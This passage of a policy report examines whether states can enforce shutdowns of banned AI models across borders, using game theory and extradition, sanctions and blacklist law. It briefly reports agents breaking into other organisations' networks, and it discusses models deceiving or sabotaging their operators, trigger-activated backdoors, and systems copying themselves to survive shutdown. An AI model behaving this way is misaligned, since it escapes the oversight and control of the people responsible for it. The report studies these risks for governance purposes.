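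An imitation is a different model with its own weights, and it is often smaller and weaker than the original. Whether it defeats the shutdown depends on why the government ordered one. If officials feared a skill, such as finding flaws in software, an imitation with that skill brings the danger back. If they had caught the original deceiving people, the imitation might or might not do the same, and someone would have to test it to find out.

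### A system that keeps itself running

In all these cases, a person or a company decides to run the model. Some writers expect that AI systems will one day run themselves, by copying their own weights to servers they rent with money they earn. The newsletter Hyperdimensional calls the arrival of such "self-sovereign" systems inevitable.

In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agent reached another company's network, but its weights stayed on OpenAI's machines, and Hyperdimensional points out that someone could in the end have cut the power. The agent made no attempt to copy itself or find other computers, so the incident is weak evidence that an agent would try to survive a shutdown.

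A system that did try would need chips like any other operator. Hyperdimensional describes the cost of chips as the one limit that comes from the technology itself, because a leading model runs on expensive hardware that somebody has to pay for every hour. The newsletter suggests giving every agent a lasting identity, so that companies could refuse to deal with agents that break the law and courts could freeze their money. It also says large computing accounts should not be anonymous. A cloud company that knows its customers would be well placed to notice one that nobody can identify. No such identity system exists yet, and it would be of little use in a country whose cloud companies did not check who their customers were.

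### Which routes an order can close

The effect of an order against a model depends first on which country issues it. A country other than the developer's home can ban the model from its government offices and make it less convenient for its public to use, as Italy and the Czech Republic did with DeepSeek. The developer's home country can do much more, but only if the developer hasn't shared the weights.

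| Route | Closed model, on an order from the developer's home state | Open-weight model, on the same order |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's service abroad | The order can end it everywhere | The order can end the official service, but other hosts carry on |
| Downloaded copies | The public has none | The order cannot recall them |
| Licence or move abroad | The order can forbid it, but may not reach weights already abroad | Nobody needs one |
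| Theft | Possible for as long as any copy exists | Nobody needs to steal what is free |
| Imitation | The imitator can collect no new answers, but keeps the old ones | Anyone with a copy can produce more answers |

For a closed model, an order from the home state can therefore quickly shut the routes that depend on the developer's cooperation, as happened in June. The weights could still be stolen, and imitations already under way could continue. The developer can reduce both risks by guarding the weights and watching for mass copying before anyone orders a shutdown.

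A government has most of its power over an open-weight model before publication, when only one company holds the files and the government can still insist on tests or a delay. Afterwards it can end the developer's own service, hold back later versions and persuade large hosts at home to drop the model. These steps would reduce the number of users, perhaps by a lot, but anyone abroad with a copy and one suitable server could keep the model running.

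## Why a state or firm would shelter a banned model, or refuse to

Many countries could run a banned model, but it is harder to say which would want to. No state is publicly known to have sheltered a model after another state shut it down, and no government has yet banned a model for the model's own misconduct. Arguments about what hosts would do therefore rest on theory, on how states have dealt with other shared dangers, and on how they treat valuable AI today.

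### The host's calculation

A host gets the use of the model and bears part of the risk. A simple rule illustrates the trade-off, though its numbers are invented. The state shelters the model if

*B* > *s* × π × *H* + *S*.

*B* is the benefit to the host. *H* is the total harm to the world if things go wrong, π is the chance that they will, and *s* is the share of the harm that falls on the host. *S* is the penalty the host expects from others. (In the earlier inequality about the Pentagon, *S* stood for the cost of switching.)

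Suppose *B* is 10, π is 0.1, *H* is 1,000 and *s* is 0.05. The world expects to lose 0.1 × 1,000 = 100, but the host expects to lose only 0.05 × 100 = 5. The host gains 10, which leaves it 5 ahead, so it shelters the model unless *S* exceeds 5. The rest of the world expects to lose 95 and gains nothing.

A host like this may shelter the model without being reckless or hostile. It may judge the danger accurately and still go ahead because most of the harm would happen to other people. With these numbers, a state refuses voluntarily only if it would bear more than a tenth of the harm, and few countries have a tenth of the world's people or wealth.

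The host also uses its own estimate of π, which may be much lower than the ordering state's. If the host thinks the chance of disaster is 0.02, its expected loss falls to 1. Such doubts are more likely when governments keep their evidence secret. In June, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, the US government gave no specifics about the jailbreak that had alarmed it. Without them, another state had little reason to believe the danger was real.

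### One host is enough

A single host may be enough to defeat a shutdown. Economists call this a weakest-link problem, because the outcome depends on the participant that does least. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, contrasted it with the usual account of public goods, in which the total is the sum of what everyone contributes. Under the weakest-link rule, the total *X* is the smallest contribution:

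*X* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ).

If each member of a group makes one link of a chain, the chain can hold only as much as its weakest link, so any one member can make the chain fail.

Barrett's *Why cooperate?* (2007) devotes a chapter to goods of this kind that states supply together. The standard example is wiping out a disease. One country's failure to eliminate the disease foils the whole effort, as Barrett explained in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006).

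Some shutdowns depend more than others on every country taking part. If a model can break into computers anywhere, one host is enough to endanger networks everywhere. But Italy's restriction on DeepSeek could protect Italians' data whatever other countries did. And a dangerous model can usually do less harm on one server than on a thousand, so reducing the number of hosts often helps even if one remains.

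The number of possible hosts makes universal refusal unlikely. Gomes counted 30 countries whose public cloud data centres had suitable chips. If each had an independent 95 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all 30 would refuse is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 per cent. At 99 per cent it would be about 74 per cent. Real decisions are not independent, since allies tend to act together, but even small doubts about each country make it less certain that all of them would refuse.

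Hirshleifer found that groups come closer to providing what they need under the weakest-link rule than with ordinary public goods. Nobody else can make up for a member who slacks, so that member loses the benefit too. He thought this helped explain why people often behave unselfishly in disasters.

But his result depends on each member valuing the good more than its own link costs. Barrett's chapter for the task force gives a way to check this for diseases. If the last country with a disease would gain by eliminating it, countries only need to coordinate. If that country would do better by doing nothing, they face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each has a reason to defect even though all would be better off cooperating.

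The host in the example fails this test. If every other state had refused the model, the host would give up a gain of 10 by refusing too, and avoid an expected loss of 5. Suppose three such states sheltered the model and each added the same risk to all three. Each would gain 10 and expect to lose 15, so all three would be better off if none sheltered it. Yet each is 5 better off sheltering it, whatever the other two do. If the first host had already created most of the danger, later hosts would add less risk and have even less reason to refuse.

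Other states could pay a host to refuse. A payment of a little over 5 would spare them an expected loss of 95. But paying all 30 countries that much would cost more than 150, and the payments might encourage other countries to say they were considering sheltering the model too.

Smallpox was an easier case, because no country benefited from having the disease. International donors spent about $98 million on eradication, which saved the world an estimated $1.35 billion a year. Even so, Barrett (2007) notes in *The Smallpox Eradication Game* that the campaign had trouble raising money and that success was not inevitable. Some countries could not eliminate the disease without help.

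Barrett argues in *Why cooperate?* that failed states can be the weak links in a common effort (discussed in Anomaly, 2009, *Book Review*). With AI, a government that cannot inspect its own data centres might have a banned model running in one of them without knowing it. That would not strictly be shelter, and a penalty would do little good, though technical help might do more.

### Rivalry and money

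A state is most likely to want a banned model if a rival would otherwise be the only one to have it. As the smallpox case suggests, the state that orders a shutdown may stop using the model but keep the weights. It would then be asking other states to give up something it still had.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers a future in which only the United States has AI that outperforms people at most mental work, and other governments fear for their countries' survival. That fear might tempt a rival to start a war to prevent that future. A rival tempted by war would surely also consider running a forbidden model, which is much cheaper and less dangerous.

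The ordering state could promise not to use the model against anyone, but Patell and Guest give two reasons why such promises are hard to believe. The gains from breaking the promise might be so large that the damage to a country's reputation would not matter. And a government's aims can change, because new people take office or because power changes the people already there.

They are less pessimistic about the likely case than about the extreme one. Rivals can't be sure that AI would allow one country to dominate the rest, or that the United States would use it that way. Given that doubt, modest reassurance might be enough to prevent a war. But a government needs much less fear to run a server for a banned model than to start a war, so the same reassurance might not stop it from sheltering the model.

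*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) represents the argument for racing to build powerful AI as a prisoner's dilemma between two countries. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Racing is better for each country whatever the other does. The same numbers describe two rivals who have both been told not to run a banned model, with running the model in place of racing.

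Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reject the argument because they think its numbers are wrong. An AI system that escapes human control endangers the country that built it as well as its rivals, so winning may be worth much less than 4. They also point out that a country can influence whether its opponent races, for example by offering to cooperate. The numbers are even more doubtful for sheltering a banned model, which goes out of date within a year or so and may not change the balance of power in that time.

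A state is also more likely to shelter a banned model if it distrusts the motives of the state ordering the shutdown. The Cairo Review's article warns that if Washington treats advanced AI mainly as an advantage to deny to China, Beijing will see safety standards as possible tools of exclusion. Beijing could then dismiss an honest warning about a model as an excuse.

Commercial gain would matter most to countries without a leading developer. The host could charge for access, attract engineers and offer its companies a better model than they could otherwise get. The price would depend on how much better the banned model was than the best legal one. In June, when cheap Chinese models were on sale, a host could not have charged much for Fable 5.

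### Reasons to refuse

A model that deceived its first owner may also deceive a new one. The new host would probably know less about the model than the developer did, and could hardly ask the developer for help if it had stolen the weights. Whether a banned model is worth sheltering therefore depends heavily on why it was banned. A model shut down over a contract, or because outsiders might misuse it, could still serve a foreign government well. A model shut down for sabotaging its operators' work would be a poor choice for anything important.

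The rule also works out differently if the danger is a catastrophe nobody could recover from. If *H* = 1,000 stands for everything all countries have, the host's share of 50 is everything the host has, and a benefit of 10 would have to be worth a fifth of that. Hardly any model would be worth that much. A state that believed in a one-in-ten chance of such a catastrophe would have good reason to refuse even without a threat of punishment. States are therefore more likely to shelter models that could do serious damage elsewhere than models they think might destroy them.

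Rivals have cooperated before on dangers that threatened both. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). In November 2024 the United States and China agreed that humans would keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither step required a country to give up a weapon it wanted, so they are only limited evidence that a rival would turn down a useful model.

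A model may also contain a deliberate trap. Bucknall and colleagues warn that when rivals build something together, one of them may insert a backdoor, a hidden way to gain access or cause harm later. A foreign model could carry the same risk. A developer, or an intelligence service that expected thieves, might train a model to write insecure code when it recognised a particular customer. The host could test the model for months without finding the trigger. The host could still use the model for work it could check, such as mathematical proofs, and keep it away from military networks.

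The countries best able to run a banned model at scale often need it least. China, for example, has good models of its own, so an American one would have to be considerably better to be worth sheltering. China might still want to study the model, or to use it for the one task at which it was the best available.

Finally, other states may retaliate, though Barrett's chapter for the task force explains why they may do so only weakly. A punishment has to leave the offender worse off than cooperating would have, but harsher punishments usually also do more harm to the states imposing them, which makes them less credible. A small host that trades heavily with the ordering state therefore has more reason to worry than a large one, which can expect others to hesitate before punishing it.

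### Why firms decide differently

A firm bears much less of the harm than a state does. Its share is tiny unless victims can sue, and even then bankruptcy limits what it can lose. But governments can hurt a firm more easily than they can hurt another country, by fining it, closing its bank accounts, stopping its chip deliveries or arresting its managers.

The figures below, also invented, describe four possible hosts facing the same danger, with π at 0.1 and *H* at 1,000.

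| Possible host | Benefit *B* | Share of harm *s* | Own expected loss | Penalty needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State with no good model of its own | 10 | 0.05 | 5 | More than 5 |
| State whose own model is nearly as good | 2 | 0.05 | 5 | None |
| Large state with much to lose | 10 | 0.2 | 20 | None |
| Firm | 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | More than 0.99 |

A firm has almost no reason of its own to refuse to shelter a banned model, but a modest penalty stops it. Much therefore depends on the government where it operates. A large cloud company with customers in many countries has a lot to lose, and would probably drop a banned model as soon as a major government asked. A small company with few assets, in a country that does not object, is much harder to deter.

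Firms sometimes act before their governments do. The Cairo Review article suggests cloud companies may become regulators of a sort, because AI developers depend on a handful of them. A cloud company that finds a banned model on its machines could raise the alarm, as Amazon did over Fable 5, although it would be reporting a paying customer.

In China, a firm's decision is harder to separate from the state's. The article describes how Beijing guides its AI companies through registration rules, access to computing power and informal instructions, with little need to take them over. A Chinese firm probably could not run a famous banned model for long unless officials tolerated it.

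### China's draft export controls

China is also considering limits on where its own models go. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A company would need permission to install a restricted model abroad, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and programming interfaces. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

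Under such a rule, a Chinese developer whose model Beijing had shut down could not legally move the weights to a data centre in another country. That would block the licensing route for closed models, much as Lutnick's order did for Anthropic's models in June. The draft exempts technology that is already public, including open weights.

The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain free to export and that one purpose of the controls was to prevent misuse. Another obvious purpose is to keep an advantage over competitors. The Cairo Review's article, published before the draft, helps explain why Beijing would be cautious. China's best developers need foreign users and open research networks, and heavy controls could damage the companies they were meant to protect.

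The draft does not address whether China would take in a foreign model, and a state that restricts its own exports could still accept another country's. But China and the United States have now both treated exporting model weights as something a government may forbid. That gives them at least one practice in common if they ever discuss returning or refusing each other's banned models.

### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

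Intelligence agencies have long wanted to read other countries' secrets while protecting their own. In December 2026 it became public that AI models might help them read those secrets but also put their own at risk.

Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement on 5 December that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics, were no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer US standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. They had told the US government and would not publish their methods. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026).

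It remained unclear how serious the threat was. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) compares two American notices from 2 December. In its own notice, the NSA called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint statement with two other federal bodies, it found no immediate and widespread threat.

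The NSA had privately asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the work and use it to make progress of its own.

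The NSA's request would have limited who had the ability without destroying it, much as governments have done with smallpox. If Washington expects China to steal the work, it must also expect China to run a stolen code-breaking model despite any shutdown order.

The host's rule gives a less certain answer. *B* would be very large for any intelligence service, but so would *s*, because the host's own banks and ministries rely on much the same cryptography as everyone else's. A state that has already moved its systems to the new standards has much less to fear from such a model, and could still use it to read messages recorded from countries that moved later. A state would therefore be most tempted to shelter the model if it had moved early and others were still catching up. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and many governments will probably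 take longer.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, argues that mathematical discoveries will not necessarily stay within one country or a few AI companies. She wants researchers to be careful about what they disclose but not to slow down, since adversaries may make similar discoveries anyway. She co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though many cryptographers have made the same argument for decades.

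Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses independently, which gives her view some support. But both are American companies at the front of the field, so their experience is weaker evidence about how soon a developer in another country would find the same weaknesses. Her argument is also about ideas, which can fit in a few pages and are easier to pass on than a model.

If Goldwasser is right, other countries will soon be able to make these discoveries with their own models and will have less reason to shelter a banned one. Shutting the banned model down would also achieve less. But a government might use her argument as an excuse to shelter the model, arguing that someone will have the ability anyway and that refusing would only leave its own country behind.

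## What extradition and safe-haven law can and cannot do

A host that has decided to run a banned model has little reason to stop when a foreign government asks. States have faced the same problem with fugitives, laundered money and unsafe ships, and have developed a good deal of law in response. Nobody wrote that law for AI models, and some of it fits them badly.

### How far a European order reaches

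In June the American government had to stretch an export law to stop Fable 5, because no statute let it recall a model. The European Union has such a statute, the AI Act, which lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, ask the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many kinds of task) to restrict the model's supply, withdraw it or recall it. The EU left this power unchanged when it amended the Act in July 2026, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 93*.

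The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, the products that companies build on models. Withdrawal prevents further supply. In a recall, the provider also gets the system back from its customers, takes it out of service or disables it. Neither requires deleting the weights, so the model behind a recalled system could stay in storage indefinitely.

A provider that ignores the Commission's request risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts 3 per cent at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. It describes recall as the most extreme measure, after demands for documents and an evaluation of the model. The Commission may instead negotiate with the provider and make the provider's promises legally binding. Those talks are optional,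 so the Commission could presumably skip them to move faster in an emergency.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. Its AI Office sent model providers the first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). When a journalist asked about the OpenAI agent incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised recall over particular incidents before (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

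The AI Office has since demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Besides the Hugging Face break-in, the inquiry covers an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. In this case, a regulator has mentioned shutdown in response to something models did, but it is investigating the companies and has not publicly asked either to withdraw anything.

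The Commission may not have the power to do so in these cases. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, and both incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI must remain under human direction* that lawyers think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's reach. The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission could argue that an agent inside another company's network meets that description. But the drafters probably had planned trials in mind, and a court might not accept the argument.

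The Act reaches abroad in one respect. Under *Article 2*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, it applies to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. An American or Chinese developer therefore has to comply or leave that market. If it leaves, lawful supply ends in the 27 member states, but the model runs as before everywhere else. The order would achieve less against an open-weight model, because Europeans could keep using copies they had already saved.

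Christoph expects central enforcement by the Commission to avoid some of the delays in European data protection law, which national regulators enforce separately. Clearview AI's case shows how long those delays can be when the company stays abroad.

### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, an American company, collects pictures of faces from the internet without permission. Its clients, usually police forces or security agencies, upload a photograph and receive similar faces from a database of billions. In May 2022 Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it more than £7.5 million. The ICO also ordered it to delete the data it had taken from British residents and collect no more, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm.

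Clearview replied that the ICO had no authority over it. In October 2023 a tribunal agreed, because the company served only law enforcement and security agencies outside Britain and the EU, and their contractors (DLA Piper's *ICO v Clearview* (2025)). Two years later a higher tribunal reversed the decision. British law covers a foreign company that monitors the behaviour of people in Britain, and the judges held that monitoring includes automatically collecting and sorting their data for someone else to use later. They also held that the law covers a foreign company whose data processing relates to monitoring by its clients (Upper Tribunal, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025)).

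That ruling sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine and the order were justified, without enforcing either. Clearview then got permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026, more than four years after the order, with the parties still arguing about whether the ICO had the power to issue it. No judgment has been reported since.

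Clearview contested jurisdiction in Britain, but in the Netherlands it did not object to its fine, which therefore became final (JURIST's *Netherlands data protection authority fines US AI company 30.5M euros* (2024)). The Dutch regulator had fined it €30.5 million in September 2024 and issued four orders, with further penalties for non-compliance, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*. France, Greece and Italy had each fined the company €20 million in 2022. CyberInsider reports that, outside Britain, Clearview neither paid nor stopped processing Europeans' data.

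European regulators had more power over Clearview's customers. The Dutch authority banned use of the service in the Netherlands and threatened heavy fines for companies that worked with Clearview (Fortune, 2024). A Dutch company has Dutch bank accounts and premises, so it has good reason to comply. But the ban does not affect the database, which Clearview keeps in use for clients elsewhere, including its home government. Cushing and Masnick, of the technology blog Techdirt, describe American immigration enforcement as spending heavily on the service.

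This is close to shelter, and the host state is also a satisfied customer. It is not quite shelter in the strict sense, because the regulators wanted people's data deleted and did not order the face-matching software shut down. Washington also had no duty to carry out another country's privacy orders, and nobody could make it do so, so it never had to decide to defy anyone.

A local order can occasionally have a wider effect than intended. Clearview argues that the British order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Clearview has reason to exaggerate, but if it cannot separate British faces from the rest, obeying one country's order would mean rebuilding the whole database. Fable 5 went offline for everyone in June for much the same reason, although Anthropic, unlike Clearview, obeyed its order.

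A presence in Europe does not guarantee quick payment either. Ireland's regulator, which oversees many American technology companies, has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines and collected barely €20 million. A court must confirm its fines before anyone has to pay, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Those companies have assets in Ireland that a court can eventually reach, whereas Clearview has little in Europe that regulators can seize.

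So campaigners have turned to the people who run Clearview AI. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could send the company's executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). The executives might then be arrested if they travelled to Europe, and extradition requests could follow (Digital Watch's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria over GDPR violations*).

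### Dual criminality

Extradition is the formal process by which one state surrenders an accused or convicted person to another. General international law does not oblige states to do this, so they make treaties, and no country has a treaty with every other. The United States has none with China or Russia. Extradition law covers people, not software, so it applies directly to whoever runs a banned model and only by analogy to the model itself.

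Most extradition treaties require dual criminality, meaning that the conduct must be an offence in both states. An Austrian request for Clearview's executives would probably fail this test in an American court, since the United States has no general equivalent of Europe's data protection law. An engineer who kept a banned model running abroad would often be protected from extradition for the same reason. Disobeying a foreign regulator's shutdown order is not a crime in most countries, and a country that had never restricted the model would have no matching offence.

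Extradition depends heavily on how the requesting state describes the conduct. In 2018 Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei, at the request of the United States, which accused her of misleading a bank about business in Iran. Her lawyers argued that the real complaint was a breach of American sanctions that Canada did not share. In 2020 a Canadian judge disagreed, because causing a bank a loss by lying to it is fraud in Canada too. A state that has ordered a shutdown would likewise do better to accuse a host's managers of helping a model hack or defraud people than of ignoring the order. That works only if the model has done such things and the managers knew. If the model had only deceived its testers, there might be no crime to charge in any country.

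States that trust each other's courts can relax the dual-criminality test. Under the European Arrest Warrant, EU members surrender suspects for a list of serious offences without checking that the act is a crime in both countries. Allies could agree on a similar list of faults in a model and promise to act on each other's findings, though states inclined to shelter a model would be the least likely to sign.

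### The political offence exception

Many states refuse to extradite people for political crimes. Belgium wrote this exception into law in 1833, and other countries copied it, partly to protect rebels from the governments they had opposed and partly to stay out of foreign quarrels. The state that receives the request decides what counts as political.

National-security exemptions give a government similar freedom over AI. The AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* traces this wording to the last stage of the negotiations and warns that it leaves legal uncertainty. If a shutdown agreement contained the same exemption, a host could keep a banned model by giving it to its intelligence service. The exemption would then cover the most strategically valuable models, which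 a host would most want to keep.

The word "exclusively" narrows the exemption a little, since a host could not also sell the model to the public. Clearview's appeal tests whether a private company can benefit from an exemption meant for its government clients. The company told the tribunal that regulating it would violate the principle that states respect each other's official acts. The tribunal rejected this and read the relevant exclusion as covering only activities that EU members had reserved to themselves. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the campaign group Privacy International argued in the Court of Appeal that only governments can claim that kind of protection. If the court agrees, a cloud company could not defend a banned model merely by pointing to its police customers, but an army could still run the model on its own machines.

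The political offence exception protects an individual from a powerful state, and courts have often applied it against the wishes of their own governments. A national-security exemption instead protects the government itself, which has little incentive to read it narrowly.

### Refusing to surrender nationals

France, Germany, Japan, China and many other countries do not normally extradite their own citizens, except under special arrangements such as the European Arrest Warrant. A government may be equally protective of a company it regards as a national champion. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google for breaking a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened it with severe consequences (Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). China's foreign ministry later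 responded similarly over DeepSeek. A request to disable either country's best model would surely meet at least as much resistance.

But when a state refuses to extradite a citizen, its laws usually let it try the person at home for crimes committed abroad. Without the prospect of a trial, the refusal only protects the citizen. Neither Trump nor the Chinese ministry offered anything comparable, such as an investigation of their own.

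Meng's case shows that a dispute between two powers can harm a third country. Days after Canada arrested her, China detained two Canadians, and it released them in September 2021, when the United States agreed to let her go home. A small state asked to seize a Chinese or American company's model would take this into account, even if it believed the model was dangerous.

### Extradite or prosecute

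Some treaties on hijacking, torture and similar crimes require a state that finds a suspect on its territory to extradite the person or submit the case to its own prosecutors. Hissène Habré, a former president of Chad, lived in Senegal for years while victims accused him of torture. Belgium wanted to try him, and in 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Senegal must prosecute him without further delay if it did not extradite him. A special court in Senegal convicted him in 2016.

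For a model, the equivalent duty would be to hand it over or disable it. This could appeal to governments that dislike taking orders, because the host could refuse to send the weights to a rival and still meet its obligation by switching the model off at home. The weakness is that the host would also keep its right to judge the evidence. Under extradite-or-prosecute treaties, a state that declines to extradite a suspect must submit the case for prosecution but need not secure a conviction. Similarly, a host could test the model, sincerely find it safe and keep running it. The duty would mean little unless the parties agreed in advance whose tests would count.

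A host asked to hand over the model may suspect that the ordering state wants the weights for itself, particularly if that state's armed forces valued the model. Extradition law has ways to deal with such suspicion. Many countries will not surrender someone who could face execution until the requesting state promises not to execute them, and a state that receives a suspect can normally try the person only for the offences named in the request. A host could demand a similar promise that the ordering state would only study or destroy the model. But this promise would be harder to verify, because nobody outside a classified network would know that a model was running on it, whereas a trial on extra charges takes place in public.

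### What surrender leaves behind

All these doctrines assume that the fugitive is in one place. When a host extradites someone, the requesting state has the person and the host does not, so both governments can see that the host has complied. A host that surrenders a model, however, can send the files and keep a copy.

Handing over the weights does little for the state that ordered the shutdown, which probably already has its own copy. That state needs the host to delete or disable every other copy, and extradition law has no procedure for checking that the host has done so.

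The law is more useful against people than against model weights, which can be in several countries at once. A company that offers a banned model to thousands of customers needs managers and skilled engineers, and those jobs could be hard to fill if taking one meant risking arrest in most of the places they might visit. That risk would have much less effect on intelligence officers who run a model for their own government, since they can stay at home.

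### Sanctions through the Security Council

When a host refuses to cooperate, other states can try to raise the expected penalty for refusal in the host's decision rule. The United Nations Security Council has the broadest legal authority to do this, because its binding decisions apply to every UN member state.

The Security Council used that authority against Libya. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie in Scotland and killed 270 people. Three years later Britain and the United States charged two Libyans and demanded their surrender. Libya relied on two of the doctrines described above, replying that its law forbade extraditing citizens and that a treaty on aircraft sabotage let it prosecute them itself. In March 1992 the Council overrode that defence by ten votes to none, with five abstentions, and banned arms sales to Libya and flights to and from the country.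 It later froze some Libyan assets and blocked some oil equipment, but never stopped Libya from selling oil, which several European countries were buying.

Libya handed over the suspects in April 1999. By then the sanctions were weakening, because African governments had announced in 1998 that they would stop observing the flight ban unless Britain and the United States accepted a trial in a neutral country. The two governments agreed, and Scottish judges tried the suspects in the Netherlands, convicting one and acquitting the other. Libya eventually accepted responsibility for its officials' actions and agreed to pay up to $2.7 billion in compensation.

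UN sanctions on Libya succeeded in getting the two Lockerbie suspects handed over for trial, but this took seven years and a compromise. A leading AI model would be obsolete long before then. Similar sanctions might still discourage other states from hosting such a model. The Security Council would also have trouble deciding when to lift them, because nobody can observe a model's deletion the way they could observe the suspects' arrival in the Netherlands.

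Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously 17 days after the attacks of September 2001, was much wider. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' money and deny them safe haven. It also told states not to accept political motives as a ground for refusing to extradite suspected terrorists. Requiring matching crimes addressed the problem of dual criminality, and the instruction on political motives addressed the political offence exception.

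Every UN member reported to the committee that oversees the resolution. Only four states had joined the treaty against terrorist financing before the attacks, and nearly all have joined since. But the resolution did not define terrorism, and some governments used their new laws against peaceful opponents. The committee could ask questions and offer help but could not punish anyone. Osama bin Laden was living in Pakistan when American forces killed him in 2011, and his successor was in Kabul when an American drone killed him in 2022. How much Pakistani officials knew about bin Laden is still disputed. This difficulty is common with havens, because a government can shelter someone by deliberately not looking for him.

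A similar resolution on AI could require all states to make it a crime to run a model that an agreed body had condemned. It would have to define its target better than the terrorism resolution did, or governments would use it to suppress models they disliked for political reasons. The larger obstacle is that the United States and China, as permanent members of the Council, could each veto a measure against itself or a friendly state. Libya had no veto in 1992, and no permanent member was willing to use one for it.

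### Blacklists and port inspections

The Financial Action Task Force, which leading economies set up in 1989 to fight money laundering, publishes lists of places with weak controls. It is not based on a treaty and cannot fine countries, but banks examine customers from listed places more closely, charge them more or drop them, so businesses there put pressure on their governments.

In 2000 the task force listed 15 countries and territories as uncooperative, among them Russia, Israel and Liechtenstein. It added eight more the next year. All of them changed their laws enough to get off the list, the last in 2006. Pakistan, which the task force put on a milder list in 2018, is a more direct example of pressure over a fugitive. In February 2020, days before a meeting on Pakistan's case, a Pakistani court jailed Hafiz Saeed for financing terrorism. India had wanted him for years over the 2008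 attacks on Mumbai. Pakistan did not hand him over, but it did detain him, and a duty to disable would require roughly the same of a host.

Listing has worked less well against governments that are already isolated. North Korea and Iran have spent many years on the strictest list, and Myanmar, the last country to leave the original list, was blacklisted again in 2022. A government can also pass laws to please the assessors and then hardly enforce them. The task force has also been gentler with large powers. It suspended Russia's membership in 2023 over the war in Ukraine but did not blacklist the country.

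A list of countries that knowingly let banned models run could work through the companies that sell chips and computing power. These companies are few and mostly depend on the United States, so they might respond even faster than banks do to financial blacklists. The threat of being listed would matter most to a country that hoped to attract data centres. A host that already owned the one or two servers it needed could ignore the list, as North Korea ignores the financial ones.

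Port inspections bypass the haven's government. A ship answers mainly to the state whose flag it flies, and some states register ships for a fee and supervise them lightly. In 1978 the *Amoco Cadiz*, a tanker under the Liberian flag, broke up off Brittany and spilled its oil along the coast. In 1982, 14 maritime authorities agreed to inspect foreign ships in their ports to common standards, and other regions followed. Inspectors can hold a dangerous ship until the owner repairs it. They treat ships from countries outside the safety treaties no more favourably than others, so an owner gains nothing in port by choosing such a flag.

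The system has made it harder to run a poorly maintained ship commercially, because most owners need access to busy ports. It has not reached ships that avoid strict ports. Hundreds of ageing tankers, some under false flags, now carry sanctioned Russian and Iranian oil to buyers who ask few questions.

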